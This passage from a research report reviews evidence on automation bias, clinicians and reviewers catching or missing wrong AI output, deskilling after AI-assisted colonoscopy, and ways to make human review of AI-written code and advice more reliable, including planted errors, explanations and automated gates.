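The letter does not forbid companies to draft documents with AI. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thought the FDA objected because nobody had reviewed the documents. She added that no one at the firm seemed to know enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. If she is right, a signature from the quality unit would have made little difference unless the signer knew the rules.

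Purolea is an extreme case. The investigators also found insects and filth in the factory, and the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. Most device makers employ people who know that validation is required. These employees are more likely to miss a less familiar requirement or a hazard specific to one device.

### Tracing a fault to AI-written code

It is unclear whether AI-written code has already caused a fault in a marketed device. Cases involving AI inside a product are easier to identify but can still be hard to interpret. Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. After the system gained AI-supported functions, there were reports of wrong instrument locations and injured patients, but they did not identify AI as the cause.

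Investigators trying to trace an injury to AI-written code would have to show that the device caused the injury, that its software was at fault, and that AI wrote the faulty part. The Therac-25 investigators had difficulty at every stage.

Staff at Yakima did not connect the first patient's injury to the machine until a second patient was hurt a year later. An overdose from the hypothetical pump could be even harder to recognise, because a seriously ill patient may get worse for many reasons. In 1989, the head of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of device-related deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. That figure is out of date, because a 1990 law made hospitals report such incidents, but staff still cannot report a device failure they have not recognised.

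Even when people suspect the device, they may blame the wrong part. Leveson and Turner note that, without a record of what the software was doing, an investigator can always attribute a software error to a momentary hardware failure. AECL did this at Hamilton when it blamed a switch. According to Leveson, such records had become common by 2017, but companies collected so much data that they struggled to spot problems before a serious accident.

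Finding out who or what wrote the code may be the hardest part of tracing an error. A developer may accept an AI agent's suggestion, edit a few lines and save the result under their own name. By the time someone is injured, perhaps years later, the developer may have forgotten or left the company. One person wrote the Therac-25's software, yet none of the AECL employees questioned in a lawsuit could describe that programmer's education or experience. The parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer.

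Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their mistakes. Leveson and Turner found that fear of lawsuits and lost business made it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. A recall notice can explain what a device does wrong and what hospitals should do about it without mentioning how the manufacturer wrote the code.

A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that AI-written code has been safe in medical devices. Manufacturers could get better evidence from their own records if developers marked each change an AI agent wrote. They could then compare how often agent-written and human-written changes needed repair, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did for open-source projects.

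## Do clinicians catch wrong output from medical AI?

Clinicians catch some wrong output from medical AI, but they miss enough that bad advice makes them less accurate, even when they are experienced or have had training in AI. They still tend to do better overall with a system that is usually right. They also reject a lot of correct advice, which was the more visible problem in a large trial in Kenyan clinics.

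In the usual experiment, researchers ask clinicians to judge cases, such as scans or written patient histories, with advice from an AI system. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong. The researchers then compare the clinicians' accuracy with that of a group who had correct advice or none.

The measured effect of wrong AI advice depends on the comparison group. Suppose clinicians score 75 percent without AI, 85 percent with correct advice and 70 percent with wrong advice. Their score with wrong advice is 15 points lower than with correct advice, but only five points lower than without AI.

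### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

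Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent of cases with flawed ones.

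These averages include three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the errors affected only the other three, accuracy on those fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the model, so some physicians may have avoided the errors only because they never looked at the advice.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

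*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial using ChatGPT-5.1, again put errors into three of six cases. Among the 72 AI-trained physicians who took part, those who saw accuracy ratings beside the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Physicians without the ratings were therefore probably still accepting errors they could have caught.

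### The model's own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors a system makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a system's own errors with 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

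Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Whether they followed CORA depended heavily on its citations:

| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

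Physicians resisted wrong answers very well unless a citation seemed to support them. However, the second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible to begin with. The physicians also had to judge every citation, which is probably more checking than most would do in a busy clinic.

When CORA was wrong, the physicians kept 65 percent of their right answers, and Chanda and colleagues argue that this shows they were not deferring indiscriminately. But the physicians still gave up about a third of their right answers, and those decisions would put patients at risk even if the physicians had thought about each one.

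Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how many shared errors the AI had caused. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 consultations, a GPT-4o assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced diagnoses that the doctor never saw.

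When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) if the assistant was visible and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) if it was hidden. Doctors would probably have made many of the 29 errors without seeing the assistant, so the difference of about 17 points is a better estimate of its influence than the 57 percent figure. That difference was not statistically significant.

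The assistant helped overall, with the right diagnosis among the doctor's top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it, after adjustment. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in practice. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

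Some physicians reject correct output too. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3 model. With the version that used tools to support its conclusions, physicians trusted wrong output 49 times and distrusted correct output five times. With the other version, the figures were 67 and 37. Giving physicians evidence they could inspect seems to have reduced both kinds of error, particularly distrust of correct output.

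In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians corrected 25.9 percent of their diagnoses with a model's help and never changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. They were experienced in the specialty and saw the same 40 cases twice on the same day, so they had thought about each case before they saw the model's advice.

### Experiments before language models

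Wrong advice from older software misled clinicians too. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, focusing on clinical decision support, software that offers advice such as a drug warning or a suggested diagnosis. Using pooled results, they estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If clinicians working alone got 20 percent of such cases wrong, wrong advice would raise this to about 25 percent.

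Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists were given a suggested rating for each of 50 mammograms and then rated the images themselves on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

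| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions. With wrong ones, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This partly contradicts Parasuraman and Manzey's view that experts are as susceptible as novices. It also means a hospital could not tell from results on ordinary cases which of its radiologists were most likely to follow wrong suggestions.

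People defer to human advice as well. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Some of what these studies call automation bias may therefore be a more general tendency to go along with a second opinion.

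Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased AI predictions in a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0 percent of the time without AI. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. It fell by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its prediction, but the difference between the two drops was not significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

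### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes clinicians accept AI output uncritically. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of cases the experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors worse, because experts under pressure gave the wrong advice more weight.

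In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant appeared to help doctors less when they had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but the result could have been chance. The two studies had 28 and 13 participants, so neither could rule out a substantial effect. Both took place outside real patient care, in which pressure can last a whole shift. The effect of pressure also matters to regulators, because the FDA considers how urgent a decision is when it assesses this kind of software.

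### Clinician, AI or both

In an early trial, physicians using GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone, which suggests that they did not accept its output uncritically. If they had, they would have done about as well as it did. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 physicians diagnose written cases, either with GPT-4 and their usual references or with the references alone. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only references.

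Those physicians had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. This is closer to disuse than to automation bias, although some may not have known how to prompt the model effectively.

Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* describes one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In another, by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial showed that physicians with AI reliably beat AI alone. Reviews from 2026 found that clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis, but the results varied widely and researchers may have left disappointing ones unpublished.

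This does not show that the clinician adds nothing, because in a written case someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and decided which facts to include. A model that does well with this summary might do much worse with a confused patient who does not mention the most important symptom.

### What planted errors can show

When researchers assign wrong AI advice at random and clinicians' accuracy falls, the advice is very probably the reason. These experiments cannot measure how much harm a system does in practice, because that also depends on how often the system is wrong.

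The rates from Chanda's study illustrate this. Physicians switched to correct advice in 64 percent of the cases they had got wrong, and gave up a right answer in 35 percent of the cases where CORA was wrong. Suppose a clinician who behaves this way is right on 80 percent of cases when working alone, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's. Over 1,000 cases:

| AI's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net change in right answers |
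|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 140 | −76 |
| 70% | 90 | 84 | +6 |
| 95% | 122 | 14 | +108 |

The clinician trusts the AI equally in every row. In the first row, the AI is wrong half the time, as it was for Qazi's treatment group, and the study would report that AI harms diagnosis. In the last row, the study would report a large benefit. Trials with opposite results can therefore both be right about how clinicians behave.

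Clinicians would probably not trust the AI equally in every row. They might become suspicious of a system that was wrong in half of cases, and less watchful with one that was wrong in one case in twenty. Experiments with many planted errors would then underestimate how readily people accept a rare one. The AI may also make its mistakes on the cases that clinicians find hard. Clinicians would then have fewer right answers of their own to abandon for the AI's wrong ones, but they would also correct fewer of its mistakes.

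Other features of these experiments could make automation bias look worse than it is. No patient comes to harm if a participant is careless, and participants may assume that the researchers have given them a sensible tool. They usually cannot examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. A short experiment also cannot show whether a participant would have caught the mistake the next day.

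### Evidence from real care

Evidence from real patients is scarcer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. These drugs can have serious side effects.

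*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in routine care, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an assistant that used GPT-4o. The assistant read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

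Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference was not significant. Clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Since the advice was mostly sound, the main problem was that clinicians did too little in response to the alerts.

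The review provides much less evidence about omission errors, because a red alert appears when the model detects a possible problem. If a clinician writes a bad treatment plan and the signal stays green, the clinician gets no warning and may feel reassured. Finding those errors would require a similar review of cases with green signals.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

A clinician who relies on AI for months might also become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. In the later period, the date of the examination determined whether the software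 was on.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. If doctors had learned to wait for a marker, they could miss polyps when the software was off. This would be similar to an omission error, except that the doctors knew they would not be prompted.

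Factors other than a loss of skill could help explain the result. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. If they were busier and looked more quickly, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

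The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the 28.4 percent they had found without it in the first. A change in patients or workload could explain lower detection in both groups, but so could doctors becoming less attentive with or without the software. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for cancer risk, hardly changed.

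In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may spend less effort scanning for polyps because the software does it, and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a polyp. This could be a sensible division of labour while the software is working, but it leaves patients less protected when the software is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori wrote in a published reply to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

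A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
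|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI was significant. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But inexperienced doctors would normally improve over the three and a half years of the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of these doctors also performed only a few examinations in the last phase.

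## Can human review be made more reliable?

Reviewers catch more AI errors when they have to think before seeing the AI's answer and when they have an easy way to check it, but they still miss many. Explanations often fail because they persuade people without making the answer easier to check. If the AI is accurate enough, a reviewer can do more harm than good by overturning its correct answers, so it matters which outputs people review.

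*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Much of the evidence on remedies therefore comes from tasks very different from code review.

| Remedy | Tasks in the main experiments | Did they involve code? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking before accepting the AI's answer | Changing ingredients in meals, reviewing AI-written drafts | No |
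| Showing uncertainty | Meals, visual puzzles, logic questions | No |
| Explanations | Product reviews, logic questions, mazes | No |
| Feedback on missed faults | Python tasks with a coding agent | Yes, but with no comparison group |
| Rewards for accuracy | Mazes | No |
| Planted errors | A Java exercise with AI suggestions | Yes, but only to measure attention |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

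People who have worked out their own answer have something to compare with the AI's. Researchers use the term cognitive forcing function for a design that makes people think before they can accept an output.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In one design, people chose first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

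| Group | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion and an explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Used one of the three forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| Had no AI | 49% | n/a |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI's advice was wrong. But accuracy across all questions barely changed (57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without), because people also followed fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

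People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Jarmak warns that teams judging these checks by user satisfaction will tend to remove the ones that work.

A newer test was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. None of these exercises significantly reduced overreliance compared with doing neither. The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but it did significantly better only than the "what if" group. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

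Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer also leaves plenty of room for error. The dermatology physicians in Chanda's study worked this way and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

In code review, deciding first could mean that, before opening a change, the reviewer lists the cases it must handle. A reviewer of the payment app might write down that the bank could post a payment but lose the reply, then notice that the tests omit this case. This should help most with omission errors, but these experiments did not test it.

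### Showing uncertainty

A system that displays its uncertainty could direct people to the answers most likely to be wrong. In the meal experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure worked no better than the explanation alone.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the best kind of help depended on the task. They gave groups of 20 people visual puzzles or logic questions from a law school admission test, and chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60 percent of them.

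| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted its correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

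On the puzzles, probabilities looked better than explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw only its answer, but also rejected more of its correct answers. The two groups' overall accuracy was about the same, at 47.0 percent and 48.5 percent respectively.

A displayed probability helps only if it is accurate for the case at hand. Suppose a bank's AI tool shows 95 percent confidence in its summaries of company accounts, but its developers calibrated that figure on personal accounts. The figure could discourage an analyst from checking the summaries that need it.

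### Why explanations often fail

An explanation should help a reviewer spot bad reasoning. But if checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem from scratch, the reviewer may skip the check and treat the explanation as another reason to accept the answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions, with about 100 people in each group. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. When the explanation supported only the AI's recommended answer, people tended to do better if that answer was right. If it was wrong, they did worse on beer reviews and logic questions but better on book reviews. Explanations written by a human expert did not solve the problem.

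Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefits. They tested this with mazes, in which a simulated AI suggested an exit and sometimes highlighted the route to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

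The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes. Solving a large maze takes much more work than checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall. People relied on wrong answers more when they were given written directions such as "left, left, up" instead of the line, because the directions described the same route but were harder to check.

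This may be why AI-written explanations helped with Cohen's logic questions. Testing a short argument against the question may be easier for a reader than working through every option. The reason is uncertain, though, because the expert explanations in Bansal's experiment did not help with similar questions.

For the infusion pump, a coding agent could explain that the code converts pounds to kilograms before calculating the dose, but a reviewer would have to trace the weight through the code to check that. A worked example with a weight in pounds would be more useful, because the reviewer can work out the expected rate from the prescription, run the code and compare the result. Jarmak suggests judging an explanation by what it lets the reviewer check that was previously impossible or too laborious to check.

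A clearer account of an agent's work does not necessarily make human review more reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent made while using the web. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. In the researchers' earlier tests, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

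### Training and feedback

Knowledge of the work seems to help reviewers more than experience with AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a fault that the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

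People fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39 percent). In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the faults and beginners fixed 17 percent, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Feedback may help too. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the other three. They fixed 28 percent of the silent faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

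Warnings and general AI courses look less promising, since the forewarned students in Skitka's study and the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's still made many errors. These results favour teaching reviewers how interest calculations go wrong and showing them faults they missed, rather than giving them another course on how language models work.

Even relevant expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for members of the public.

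### Personal accountability

People check more when a correct answer is worth more to them. In one of the maze experiments, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell as they increased the payment for accuracy. This supports the idea that people choose how much effort to spend on checking. But a bonus for solving mazes is a poor proxy for professional responsibility, because a reviewer may be held responsible for a fault years after approving it.

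Accountability can also encourage the wrong behaviour. A bank that penalises reviewers for faults but not for delays gives them a reason to reject sound changes, while penalising delays more gives them a reason to approve bad ones. Jarmak adds that a named reviewer needs the power to reject the work or demand more evidence. Naming a reviewer without that power gives the organisation someone to blame but doesn't make the review more reliable.

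### Planted errors

Ordinary review records do not show how vigilant reviewers are, but an organisation can measure this by inserting known errors into AI output and counting how many of those errors the reviewers catch.

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of planted errors with 55 programming students. Their tool suggested one line of code at a time, which students could accept by pressing the tab key. Occasionally the suggestion was misleading, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted suggestions more often also accepted more of the misleading ones, a strong correlation of 0.73. But accepting misleading suggestions was only weakly related to how well the finished program worked (a correlation of −0.17). Some students may have accepted a bad line and repaired it later, so a planted error can measure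 attention at one moment without measuring the quality of the final result.

The study did not test whether planted errors make people more careful. Dissanayake's experiment suggests that any effect could be brief. People caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

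*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for planting errors: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known error. The verified copy matters in a bank or device company because a planted error that everyone misses must never reach a customer or patient.

A manager can learn little about one reviewer from a few planted errors. Someone who catches 70 percent of them has a 34 percent chance of catching all of the first three. Difficulty also matters, since Dissanayake's participants fixed between 8 and 75 percent of silent faults, depending on the task. Comparing reviewers fairly would require many errors of realistic difficulty.

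### Limits on the size of a change

Smaller changes may make review more reliable because they take less effort to check. A reviewer can follow 50 lines of code more easily than 600, and will have less reason to rely on the agent's summary. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, developers were more willing to review AI-written changes of limited scope. These are reasons to expect that a size limit would improve review, but they do not show how many more faults reviewers would find.

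A limit on the size of each change could also hide some faults. If the pump's weight conversion arrives in one change and the dose calculation in another, each may look correct by itself. Smaller changes also mean more approvals for the reviewer. Jarmak points out that the size of a change is a poor measure of its risk, because one altered line can change every customer's interest.

Dividing a review by claim may work better than dividing it by length. Liu and Gao found that telling AI code reviewers to be sceptical did not reliably stop them from accepting false assurances. Checking each assurance separately raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but a second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. A human reviewer could also check one claim at a time, such as the claim that the pump uses the converted weight, but the experiment included no human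 reviewers.

### When deferring to the AI makes sense

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI might do better to accept everything. Suppose the AI is right with probability p. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. Accuracy after review is then:

accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

This is higher than p, the AI's accuracy alone, only when:

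(1 − p)c > pf

If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer corrects 60 percent of its errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about 3.2 percent of the AI's correct answers. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer would correct 30 of 50 errors. Wrongly overturning 30 of the 950 correct answers would cancel that gain.

The people in Cohen's experiments were far above this limit. In the best group, which answered logic questions with AI-written explanations, c was 47.5 percent and f was 10.8 percent. Review raised accuracy to 72.5 percent because the AI alone was right only 60 percent of the time. At the same rates, review would stop helping once the AI was right about 81 percent of the time, and it would reduce accuracy from 95 percent to about 87 percent.

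This objection has wider support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore says that oversight should reduce both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention adds.

The two rates would probably change with a better AI, and professional reviewers may do better than Cohen's participants. But the condition explains why general scepticism is a poor remedy, because it raises f along with c. An easy, reliable check works better, since it helps people reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones.

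### Where review is worth the effort

Average accuracy counts every error equally, however serious it is. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer performing at Cohen's best rates would correct about 24 errors in 1,000 cases and overturn about 103 correct answers. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as overturning a correct answer. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch severe errors as often as minor ones.

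In code review, wrongly approving a change can do much more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Rejecting a correct change to an infusion pump may take up a developer's afternoon, and the developer can still show that the code was right, while approving a faulty change may kill a patient. In diagnosis, replacing a correct AI answer with a wrong one may be as harmful as leaving an AI error in place, so the case for overriding a very accurate system is weaker.

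Average accuracy also does not show how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one system needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the other needed review of 29.6 percent.

Accuracy can improve when people decide only some of the cases. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of using the AI's answer whenever the AI rated it much more likely than the next option, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent when participants decided every case. Because the researchers applied this rule to answers they had already collected, it still needs to be tested on new participants.

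If reviewers decide how closely to check a change only by how confident the AI is, they would miss errors that the AI makes confidently, so they also have to consider the harm an error could cause. Suppose a bank's reviewer has eight hours to check 40 changes. Dividing the time equally allows 12 minutes for each. The reviewer could instead spend an hour on each of the five changes that affect payments or interest, and about five minutes on each of the others. Someone would still need to examine a random sample of the others in depth, in case a change that looks harmless affects a payment.

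Review is most worthwhile where an error would do great harm but is easy to check for, as when a reviewer runs the pump's calculation for a patient whose correct rate is known. Some dangerous errors are harder to check for. To notice that an AI-drafted risk file leaves out a hazard, the reviewer may have to list the hazards independently before reading the draft, which takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

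## Which checks work when the reviewer is not alert?

A check can work without an alert reviewer if it runs automatically and blocks the release or action when the software fails it. It also has to rest on different assumptions from the code, or it will miss the faults that the code's author missed. Independent tests, limits in the running product and machine-checked proofs can meet these conditions, but they all depend on someone correctly stating what the software should do. AI reviewers are a useful extra check, although false reassurance misleads them much as it misleads people.

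A failed check stops a change only if the team has set it up to do so. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the change. If a bank's test system reports failures by email and releases the software anyway, the check still depends on someone reading the email.

### Why checks must fail independently

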